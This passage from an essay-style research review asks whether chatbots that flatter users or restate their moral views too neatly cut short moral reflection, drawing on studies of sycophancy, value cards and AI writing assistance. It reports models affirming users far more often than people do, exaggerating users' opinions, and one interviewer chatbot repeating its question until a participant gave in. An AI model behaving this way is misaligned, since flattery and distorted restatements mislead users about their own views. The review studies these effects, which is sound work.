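A simple test for this effect is to show people some summaries the model wrote about somebody else. In a similar test by Yun and colleagues, participants preferred answers based on their own chats to answers based on random values, so they weren't accepting just anything.

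### People tidy their own views

Some of the added coherence comes from the person, before a model is involved. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had people rate a series of arguments separately, then presented the same arguments in a lawsuit over a message on an internet bulletin board. At first, a person's opinion on one point did little to predict their opinion on another. As they worked towards a verdict, they came to rate the arguments on their own side as stronger and those on the other side as weaker, even when the arguments were unrelated. Holyoak and Simon call these changes coherence shifts. The shifts began before people had committed to a verdict, so they were not just justifications for a decision already made. Simon, Holyoak and colleagues later found similar shifts when people chose between job offers.

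One explanation is that beliefs that fit together strengthen one another and conflicting beliefs weaken one another until one set prevails, and that people's conclusions also affect how they judge the evidence. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that people don't notice they are adjusting their beliefs and so never ask whether a change was justified. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applies a related idea to the ratings developers use in preference training, arguing that people construct preferences while answering instead of recalling existing ones.

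Ana decided to hide her father's diagnosis from him long before she opened the chatbot. By then she may have remembered him as more fragile, or less curious about his illness, than he was, because that fit her decision. A summary that reported these beliefs would be coherent, but Ana, rather than the model, would have made them fit together.

A model may not be responsible for all the coherence in its summary, because people also tidy their views when they restate them. The fair comparison is between the summary and what the person thinks at the time, as far as anyone can establish that without showing them the model's version. Suppose Ana's account contains three conflicts, and a summary she writes herself the next day contains two. If the chatbot's summary contains none, her own tidying doesn't explain why those two are missing. The third omission is harder to attribute, because she may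 have changed her mind or left it out for brevity.

Researchers should also ask for the person's own summary before showing them the model's. While deciding whether the model's portrait is accurate, someone who leans towards accepting it may bring their other views into line with it. These coherence shifts are incomplete, though. Ana still felt bad about her father months after her decision, and a conflict that has lasted that long probably belongs in the summary.

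### Value cards

The Meaning Alignment Institute made the largest early attempt to have a model write down people's values and ask whether they recognised them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview a representative sample of 500 Americans to collect values for training AI models. The interviews began with one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do.

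The interviewer turned each person's answers into a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when making a choice. One card, "Honest Exchange", lists precise wording and openings for the other person to share what they know. If people offered a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asked what good it protected or asked for a story about a time they had lived by it. Participants then judged whether some cards were wiser than others in particular situations, and the researchers combined these judgements into what they call a moral graph.

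Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the final graph. People whose first answers sounded ideological felt just as well represented as the others.

The card format itself also adds some coherence. "Lying to people you love is wrong" is a rule, so the interviewer would have asked Ana what is behind it, perhaps trust. That question is reasonable and could help her. But each card describes one value whose parts belong together, and a card about trust would have no obvious place for the fact that she broke her rule and thinks she was right to.

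An appendix describes a procedure close to Forer's. When a new card seemed to match an existing one, the software showed the participant the existing card instead and asked how well it represented them. Ninety-five per cent of participants felt these shared cards represented them well. The project ended with 85 distinct cards for nearly 500 people, so most participants must have received a card that began in someone else's interview.

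Perhaps many people do share the same values. The software combined two cards only if a model judged that people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things, which is much stricter than giving everyone the same sketch. But the Forer effect would also produce a high acceptance rate. Showing some participants a card from a stranger with different values would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

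Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from interviews about all three questions and asked which would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants picked cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were general enough to suit almost any situation, although participants did turn down most of them.

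High endorsement therefore shows that people found the process acceptable, and many also said it had clarified what matters to them. It doesn't show that a reader could use a card to tell its owner from other people, or that the card includes the owner's doubts and exceptions. Later work has concentrated on how to use the cards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, presents moral graphs as one of the "thick models of value", structured descriptions of values that could guide both AI systems and institutions.

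### Accepting a model's version of one's own opinion

The experiment in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to Ana's case. In it, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model from mid-2025 (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote another version from the person's agreement rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers edited the model's version until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would use that version or their own paragraph to explain their view to someone.

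Writers edited the model's version only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. They preferred it to their own version in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, or a third of all cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the model-assisted versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure, near the bottom of the confidence range, gained 18.3 points in confidence, while those near the top gained 2.6. The distortions were about half as large when the model worked from a full paragraph instead of a rating or bullet points. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

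People who accept a restatement may not have noticed the change, or they may have noticed it and liked the result. To find out which, Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of 669 writers about such effects, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings changed neither how often people edited the text nor how often they preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk probably isn't the explanation. That seems right, but someone could know that models tend to exaggerate and still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph.

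Another experiment gives better evidence that people liked something about the distorted versions. The researchers generated several versions and automatically selected the one that best preserved the writer's stance. This more than halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the model's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers value seeming confident, clear and knowledgeable, and the selected versions conveyed these qualities less than the usual ones did. Writers seem to have accepted the exaggeration along with the qualities they wanted.

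Some of those preferences may be sensible. The researchers measured how readers' impressions of the two texts differed, not how far either text was from the writer's opinion. People who write hesitantly may hold their views firmly, and a more confident version could be closer to what they think. Ana might likewise recognise the chatbot's principle as something she has always believed. But the software records the same "accept" whether she has recognised her view, changed it, enjoyed the compliment or skimmed the text.

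### When people object

People do reject poor descriptions of their ethics. In the study by Yun and colleagues, three-quarters of participants chose the chart based on their own answers over the model's chart. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred their own paragraph to the model's in 16% of cases. How often people notice an alteration depends heavily on its subject.

| What the researchers altered | Study | Alterations people missed at the time |
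|---|---|---|
| Choice between two AI responses | Wu | 91% |
| Choice between two faces | The first experiment | 87% |
| Political answers before an election | Hall and colleagues, 2013 | At least 78% |
| General moral principles | Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 66% |
| Current moral issues | Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 51% |
| Policy proposals | Strandberg and colleagues | 50–52% |

In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then had to justify their choice. On some trials, the page showed the response they had rejected instead. They had no earlier opinion about these texts, which probably helps explain why they missed so many of the swaps. The election result doesn't fit this pattern, since people presumably had views about the issues. The studies also used different procedures, so the table is only a rough guide.

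Comparisons within studies are more reliable than comparisons between them. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people's average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the altered answers they corrected and 58 for those they accepted. People who did better on a short test of analytical reasoning also caught more alterations. A strong view helps only when it is about the particular question, because people who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better in the 2012 survey. Even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale, people missed 31% of the reversals.

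Forer's results suggest that specific claims are easier to check than general ones. The moral survey only partly supports this. Participants spotted more reversals on concrete issues than on abstract principles, but the difference came from those who were politically active.

Seeing the original words should also help. In most of these experiments, people had no copy of their first answer to compare with the altered one. The clearest evidence for this comes from AI models. When Wu told DeepSeek-R1 that it had chosen the opposite response, it accepted this 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation and 51.7% when only its choice was. Nine of the 15 models Wu tested almost never accepted the false claim when they could see their reasoning. People may not behave the same way, and a comparison can't help those who prefer the altered version, as many of the political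 writers did even though they could compare it with their own paragraph.

If these conditions apply to restatements, Ana would probably be quick to object to a summary that said she had wronged her father, since she has a definite view on that and the claim is unwelcome. She would be less likely to object if the summary left out her brother or her bad feeling. Flattery may also have mattered in *Depolarizing American voters*, in which false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate. The feedback described their altered answers positively, and the researchers suggest that the results might have been different if they had called people "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded. Letting people correct their own summaries could therefore remove the unflattering errors but leave the flattering ones.

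Even an objection doesn't guarantee a correction. In one value-card interview, a Christian participant thought abortion was murder but would have had one during a pregnancy scare in college. GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed with it only for Christian users, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and asked again whether it was satisfactory. The participant said no. When the chatbot asked a third time, the participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked the participant for submitting the value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

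## What validation and tidy summaries do to moral reflection

If Ana accepts the chatbot's reply as her own view, she may also stop thinking about what she did. She came to the conversation with a rule, a decision that broke it and a bad feeling, and she could have worked on any of them. She leaves with a theory on which there is nothing left to work on. The worry that this cuts her reflection short rests on three premises:

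1. When people notice a conflict among their moral views, they tend to revise those views.
2. A tidy restatement hides the conflict.
3. A tidy restatement feels clear, and people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they can stop thinking.

If all three premises are true, someone who accepts a tidy restatement will tend to stop before revising anything. Each premise is a claim about what people do, so philosophy alone can't establish it.

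### Noticing a conflict and losing sight of it

The first premise describes what people are supposed to do in reflective equilibrium, but they may not do it. Ana felt bad for months without changing her rule or her verdict. In Holyoak and Simon's lawsuit experiments, people's opinions came to fit together without deliberate revision. To support the premise, researchers would have to collect conflicting moral claims from people, point out the conflict to a random half, and find that this half more often changes a claim, adds an exception, or decides after some thought that both claims stand.

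The tendency doesn't have to be strong to matter. Suppose 30% of people revise their views after noticing a conflict and 10% revise them without noticing one. If a tidy restatement stops half its readers from noticing a conflict they would otherwise have seen, it prevents a revision in 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 10%, of readers. These numbers only illustrate how the first two premises combine. Little is lost if people rarely revise their views even after noticing a conflict, or if they remember the conflict when the summary leaves it out.

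The second premise is true of the text by definition when a restatement imposes coherence by leaving out a conflict, but it may not be true of the reader. Ana could read a summary that omits her conflict and still remember it, although research on choice blindness suggests that many people would miss the change. To test this directly, researchers could give people either a tidy or a faithful restatement and then ask them to list the points on which their own views conflict.

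A polished summary might even expose gaps that vague wording had hidden. Aurin concedes this possibility in *How Language Models Reshape Human Cognition Through Idealized Feedback*, while arguing that people adapt their thinking to a model's more fluent version of it and mistake the fluency for truth. The essay contains no data, and Aurin acknowledges the irony of having written it with a language model.

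### Clarity as a reason to stop

The third premise comes from Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity*, which distinguishes understanding something from feeling that one understands it, and calls the feeling "clarity". Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a quick way to decide when to stop for now. Nguyen suggests that they treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal to stop. This is usually sensible, because people who feel that they understand something often do. But anything that produces the feeling without the understanding can lead people to stop before they find flaws in their thinking.

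Nguyen says this feeling consists largely of "cognitive epiphany", the pleasure of seeing scattered pieces fall into a coherent pattern, and "cognitive facility", the sense of being able to classify and explain new cases with ease. The chatbot's principle could give Ana both. Her honesty and her silence about the diagnosis suddenly fit together, and "care decides when truth is told" gives her something to say about almost any family secret. The false sense of clarity will last if she stops testing the principle before she reaches her brother's debts, where it runs into trouble.

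Some psychological evidence is consistent with this. Studies that Nguyen cites found that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font, apparently because those are easier to process. Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on ease is a good strategy when most of the claims a person encounters are true. The strategy is less reliable with a language model, because its sentences read smoothly whether or not they are accurate. Still, these studies measured whether people believed a statement, not whether they stopped thinking about it. Nguyen grants that ease alone might not end an important inquiry, so the argument relies on the richer feeling of understanding.

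Misleading clarity is especially risky in ethics. If an engineer's theory of bridges is wrong, the bridges fall down, and the engineer learns to distrust the theory however clear it seemed. Nguyen points out that ethics has no equivalent test. If the chatbot's principle is wrong, nothing obvious will happen to Ana, so she gets no warning that its clarity has misled her.

Much of Nguyen's discussion concerns deliberate manipulation, such as conspiracy theories. Nguyen also discusses the numerical scores that bureaucracies use to measure performance, which are closer to a chatbot's summary. Administrators often introduce such scores for good reasons, and people can mistake a step count for health without anyone intending it. Likewise, a summary can be too clear because a developer wanted short, readable answers.

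Nguyen presents the link between feeling clear about something and ending inquiry into it as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, makes the related claim that the experience of something seeming clear can sometimes compel belief and so do epistemic damage. This supports the idea that clarity can mislead, but being unable to doubt something differs from deciding to stop looking into it. To test Nguyen's hypothesis, researchers would need to give people restatements that have the same content but differ in how clear they feel, then record how long people keep thinking and whether they raise further cases.

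Validation could also end reflection, because someone who hears that she was right has less reason to reconsider, even if she can still see every conflict in her views. Agreement can also make her more certain without giving her any new reason for her view. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, in a version of the psychologist Wason's 1960 task. Feedback that confirmed people's guesses made them more certain without bringing them closer to the rule. The same could happen to Ana if the chatbot supplied one case after another in which care justified keeping a secret. Each case would fit the chatbot's principle but might also fit a narrower one about dying people, so she would grow more confident without learning which principle she holds.

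### Approval and disapproval after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the main experiments on how validation affects people's judgement of their own conduct. Cheng also led the work on *ELEPHANT*.

The paper begins by measuring how often 11 models affirm what a user has done, and reports that they do so 49% more often than people. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and models about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases, against a human baseline of zero, so no relative increase can be calculated. The two differences average 49.5 points, close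 to the reported figure. However, the rates for advice count only replies that explicitly took a side, and the median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 questions.

The three experiments that followed had 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum where readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of a chatbot. According to the instructions published in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version treated the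 user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated them as the opposite.

The table shows how ratings after approval differed from ratings after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7. The percentages are relative to the ratings after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
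| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Three-quarters of the people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with half of those who had read an approving one.

A friendlier tone did not change these judgements. Whether people believed a person or an AI had written the reply made no difference either, although they trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. When participants in the live chat described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those who had used the approving version called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for the disapproving version.

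One exploratory result bears on the second premise. In the live chats, the approving chatbot mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving one. Someone who hears nothing about the other side has one less source of conflict to notice. If Ana's chatbot leaves out what her father might have wanted, she could feel settled for the same reason. But Cheng and colleagues did not vary this feature separately, so it may not be what changed people's minds.

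The design's largest gap is the lack of a comparison group that used a neutral chatbot or none at all. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. After the live chat, people's average rating of how right they were was about 4.2 with a disapproving chatbot and 5.2 with an approving one, as estimated from the reported difference and percentage. Without a comparison group, the difference could mean that approval raised the rating, disapproval lowered it, or both.

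It's also unclear whether participants in the live chat should have been more willing to apologise. Nobody had established who was at fault in their quarrels, and the disapproving chatbot was instructed to blame them whatever they had done, so some may have decided to make an apology they didn't owe. This is less of a problem for the imagined quarrels, which the forum had judged, but participants were less personally invested in those. All the ratings were collected straight after a single exchange, so they don't show whether anyone returned to the question later, as someone still reflecting would.

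### Advice that pulled people away from their first leaning

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment that did include people without a chatbot. The experiment gave each of about 1,500 people ten of 30 decision tasks from earlier economics research. Eight of the tasks had a moral side, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to take prize money from the winner of a contest and give it to the loser.

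People first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending little or a lot. Next, depending on the task, they had no chat, or they chatted with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted three minutes on average, and the opening message stated which way the person leaned. Then they made their decision.

If flattery drives people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after chatting. Conlon and Schwardmann calculated the change in the gap between them as

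change in gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

where "up" and "down" are the higher and lower options in a task, and a standard deviation of the choices made without a chat serves as the unit. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. The gap therefore changed by −0.113 − 0.103, or −0.216, and shrank by about a fifth.

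| Condition | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by all of the researchers' measures. It raised more points for a person's leaning than against it, and it tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks. People still moved away from their leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, most of that movement disappeared, and the gap was statistically no different from the gap without a chat. So sycophancy pushed people towards their first leaning, but not enough to outweigh the chat's other effects.

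The gap between the groups shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Moral tasks did not differ significantly from the rest. The gap showed signs of widening only in a task about how much people would pay for coffee. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive the groups apart.

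The most likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people who chatted made smaller errors. The gap also shrank more in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments, but not in longer conversations or ones where it asked more questions. These are only correlations, but they suggest people weren't moving away from their leaning just because they had more time to think. Conlon and Schwardmann add that a new consideration may work by drawing attention to something a person had neglected, which would be a kind of reflection.

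They also propose that people allow for flattery. Suppose the reasons for a plan deserve 4 out of 10, but a chatbot always adds two points. A user who knows this hears 6, subtracts 2 and gets 4. If the chatbot starts adding four points, the same user hears 8 and ends up at 6. Someone who never adjusts would have ended up at 6 when the chatbot was adding only two. This would explain why ordinary sycophancy did little harm while an unfamiliar amount of it did more. It also fits the finding that people who use AI at least weekly moved further from their leaning than others did.

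For moral questions, a smaller gap between generous and less generous people isn't necessarily an improvement. There is no correct amount to send to a stranger, so people who become more alike may have learned from each other's reasons or may have lost a real difference. After chatting with the ordinary chatbot, people also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. If Nguyen is right, that confidence could stop them from thinking further, even though the conversation had introduced new considerations.

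### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that people stay closer to their original view after talking to a more agreeable chatbot than after talking to a less agreeable one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the gaps produced by the two chatbots differed by 0.18. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so an ordinary conversation could have made people more self-critical than they would have been alone.

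The replies also differed in content. About 38% of the points that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, while the approving chatbot in the quarrel study had instructions to treat the user's conduct as justified. Each team says that its chatbot resembles commercial ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models on the opening messages from their study and found about three-quarters of them less sycophantic than their ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Both teams could be right, because a reply can approve of what someone did and still mention two reasons against it, and neither a measure of approval nor a count of reasons would fully capture such a reply.

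The chatbots also had different information in each task. In the decision experiment, the opening message set out the problem, so the chatbot could do a calculation or point out a risk the person had overlooked. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one person's account. It could ask Ana what her father would have wanted to know, but an approving chatbot seems less likely to ask.

The outcomes may matter most. It is easy to change a decision about a few dollars before making it. If Ana decided that she wronged her father, she would think worse of herself about something she can no longer put right, so she has more reason to accept a chatbot's agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity. This remains a guess, since neither study used the same chatbot for both kinds of question.

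### Moral judgements in real conversations

Both experiments assigned people a chatbot and a topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how AI affects people's judgement in ordinary use, by having software rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They use "values" to mean deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these principles for themselves. Their example of the second kind of disempowerment is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows the forest matters ecologically,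 but a conversation with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into believing that economic needs should override its protection. The person's judgement no longer reflects what they care about, even though they have the facts right.

The researchers couldn't tell from a transcript whether a user's value judgements had been distorted, so they rated the potential for it. A conversation has potential for value judgement distortion when the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. In some of the conversations they describe, the assistant called a third party "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping the user clarify their own values.

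Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, potential for distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, and severe potential for value judgement distortion was rarer still. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people are likely to describe a dilemma like Ana's. Sharma and colleagues note that even a low rate affects many people when hundreds of millions use AI assistants.

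A high potential for harm doesn't mean that harm occurred, since someone may ask a chatbot for a moral verdict, read it and ignore it. The researchers did find some signs of actual harm, including users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Those users had noticed that an action didn't fit their values, but a person whose value judgement has shifted may feel no regret, because the new judgement feels like their own.

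The definition could also miss cases like Ana's. She described her views and got back a principle she had never stated. If she adopts it without thinking it through, her judgement may no longer reflect her own values, even though she never asked the chatbot to decide whether she was right. The rarity of severe cases is therefore reassuring about people who let a chatbot make their moral judgements, but much less so about people whose views a chatbot has reworded.

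### Which chatbot people prefer

People who dislike flattery could protect their own reflection by choosing a chatbot that challenges them, but the evidence is mixed on whether people do dislike it. After the live chats in the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the approving chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving one's, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

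In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. This was a fairer choice than one between a sycophantic chatbot and one instructed to blame the user, which is not an attractive alternative. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective.

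The reason people gave matters especially for restatements. Someone choosing an adviser might accept feeling less understood in return for better advice, but feeling understood is the obvious test of a summary of one's own ethics. If agreement makes people feel understood, Ana could prefer the flattering summary because it seems more accurate, even if she doesn't care about the compliment.

Real users also seem to like some of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. In feedback about Claude, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. People who leave feedback may differ from those who don't, and the researchers acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the assistant.

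Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by only 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable. People may like being agreed with up to roughly the level that companies already provide.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with chatbots that were either more or less sycophantic. They reported being more engaged in the task with the less sycophantic chatbot and rated it higher for offering alternative ideas. Most didn't notice the sycophancy, and some blamed themselves for its effects. One participant thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the participant's questions weren't open-ended enough. The problems were technical, but people could easily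 make the same mistake about ethics. If Ana's chatbot raises no difficulties, she may conclude that there are none, or that she has explained herself well.

### What the experiments leave untested about restatement

The studies differ in what people received from the software, and none of them tested a restatement of a person's moral views.

| Study | What people received | What the researchers measured |
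|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval or disapproval of their conduct | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair, trust |
| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Feedback on their guesses | Discovery of a rule, confidence |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Conversations in three styles | Choice of chatbot and reasons for it |
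| Conlon and Schwardmann | Advice before a decision | Decisions, accuracy, confidence |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Help with technical problems | Engagement and other ratings |
| Sharma and colleagues | Ordinary conversations with Claude | Potential for distortion, user approval |

The results on validation probably apply to summaries to some extent. A summary that calls Ana's ethic thoughtful and explains why she was right is a form of approval, and approval left people more convinced of their own side than disapproval did. Approval may have a stronger effect in a summary, because it looks like a description of her rather than an opinion about her.

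The reassuring result on advice is harder to apply to restatements. In that experiment, outside information seems to have pulled people away from their first leaning, and a restatement isn't supposed to add any. The closest it can come is to remind the person of something they said and have stopped thinking about. For Ana, that would be her verdict on her brother, which counts against the chatbot's principle much as an opposing argument counts against a leaning, but a tidy summary leaves it out.

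Ana can discount the word "thoughtful" if she knows that chatbots praise everyone. A flattering summary that leaves something out would be harder to allow for, because even if she suspected an omission, she wouldn't know what was missing. She would have to go back over her own views to find it, and she has little reason to do that if the summary has already made the matter feel clear.

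## Whether a more coherent statement is a distortion or a help

A tidy restatement can be closer to what someone means than their own words are, although the chatbot's reply to Ana has mostly looked like a loss. People tend to state moral rules without the exceptions. Someone who says that lying is wrong would probably still lie to a burglar about whether anyone is upstairs, and a listener who called this a contradiction would have misunderstood them. A summariser that takes every sentence literally can make a person look less consistent than they are, which is as much an error as making them look more consistent than they are.

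### The case for tidying

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson held that interpreters should follow a principle of charity, preferring readings on which a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Davidson thought we could not interpret people without it. We work out what people believe from what they say and do, and if someone's statements constantly contradicted one another, we would have no grounds for crediting them with any particular belief. An apparent contradiction is therefore some evidence that the listener has misunderstood.

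People also follow rules that they can't state. Most English speakers notice that "the red big house" sounds odd but can't say why, and a linguist who writes down the rule describes something those speakers already knew how to use. Rawls compared describing a person's moral sense to the linguist's work. If the comparison is right, a principle could be Ana's even though she has never put it into words, and a summariser could disregard a remark that didn't fit the principle, much as a linguist disregards slips of the tongue.

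In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) explain Peter Singer's objection that on this reading people could revise a moral commitment only if it was a slip. They set the reading aside because they don't see reflective equilibrium as a way of describing someone's moral sense. A restatement is meant to describe a person's ethics, so the comparison with linguistics suits it better. But a linguist finds out which remarks are slips by asking the speaker about more sentences, and nobody asked Ana whether she had misspoken about her brother.

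The most developed proposal for using language models in this way comes from Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024). They point out that most people have no worked-out system of moral beliefs to apply to each decision. Their hypothetical system, iSAGE, would learn from material the user chose, such as written reflections, answers to ethics questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. When asked for advice or insight, it would describe the kind of person who makes the choices the user has made, which values that person puts first, and what that person would probably do now. It would also give its confidence and the factors behind its answer. The user could reject the description, but Giubilini and colleagues argue that the user would still learn something from having to think about whether it fits.

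They expect iSAGE to provide a check on people's memories, since people tend to remember their own choices in a self-serving way. They also expect that it could serve as a "moral mirror" by pointing out where someone's conduct departs from their values. In their example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could detect that she is visiting her family less often and alert her.

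Alex would end up with a clearer account of herself that contains more conflict than the one she started with. Giubilini and colleagues hope that people who see such a gap will close it, but expect them to do so by changing their ideals or behaviour. Their proposal therefore supports clearer statements, but not summaries that remove conflicts. The proposal is also untested. They cite evidence that models can infer preferences, but none from systems that offer moral guidance or self-knowledge. They also worry that users might lose confidence in their ability to describe themselves.

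The person's own reaction may be the most persuasive evidence for a tidy version. If Ana reads the chatbot's reply and says it is what she had been trying to say, few people are better placed to judge. But research on choice blindness gives reason for caution, since people also recognise themselves in answers they never gave. Her recognition would count for more if she could say what the principle implies about her brother and still accept it.

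### Conflict without contradiction

The principle of charity doesn't support the chatbot's reading, because a better one is available. Ana's first three claims contradict one another only if "wrong" means wrong all things considered. If other duties can outweigh the duty not to lie, her silence was a lie and she was still right to stay silent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an example from Plato's *Republic* of one duty overriding another. Socrates says you shouldn't return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. You still owe it to him, and you can give it back when he recovers. Ana's father has died, so if she owed him the truth, she can't tell him later. This may be one reason she still feels bad.

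A duty can also disappear. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a reason from cancelling it. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and then have to take a neighbour to hospital, the emergency outweighs your promise, and you probably owe your friend an apology. If your friend releases you from the promise, you have nothing to apologise for. The chatbot's principle works more like the release. If care determines when Ana should tell the truth, she never owed her father the truth in cases where care required silence.

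| What Ana said | If care outweighed her duty | If care cancelled her duty |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to people you love is wrong | Kept | Kept |
| Withholding a diagnosis is lying | Kept | Dropped |
| She was right to hide the diagnosis | Kept | Kept |
| Her brother was wrong to hide his debts | Kept, if sparing the family worry wasn't reason enough | In doubt |
| She feels bad about her father | She failed to give him something she owed him | She has no breach of duty to feel bad about |

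Both readings make Ana consistent. The first also keeps everything she said and explains how she feels, so a charitable interpreter should prefer it. It is still a guess, because she might hold an absolute rule against lying and have contradicted herself. To find out, the chatbot could have asked whether she thinks she told a lie that was right to tell, or no lie at all.

Consistent rules can still conflict in practice. The encyclopedia quotes a test from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, on which a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Don't lie to people you love" and "spare them pain" pass, because we can imagine a world in which the truth never hurts, but in the actual world it sometimes does. Similarly, a defence lawyer whose client has lied in court has to keep the client's confidence and be candid with the judge,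 even though those duties would be compatible if clients never lied. A summary can therefore present Ana's principles as consistent and still report that she had to break one of them.

### Regret that is not a mistake

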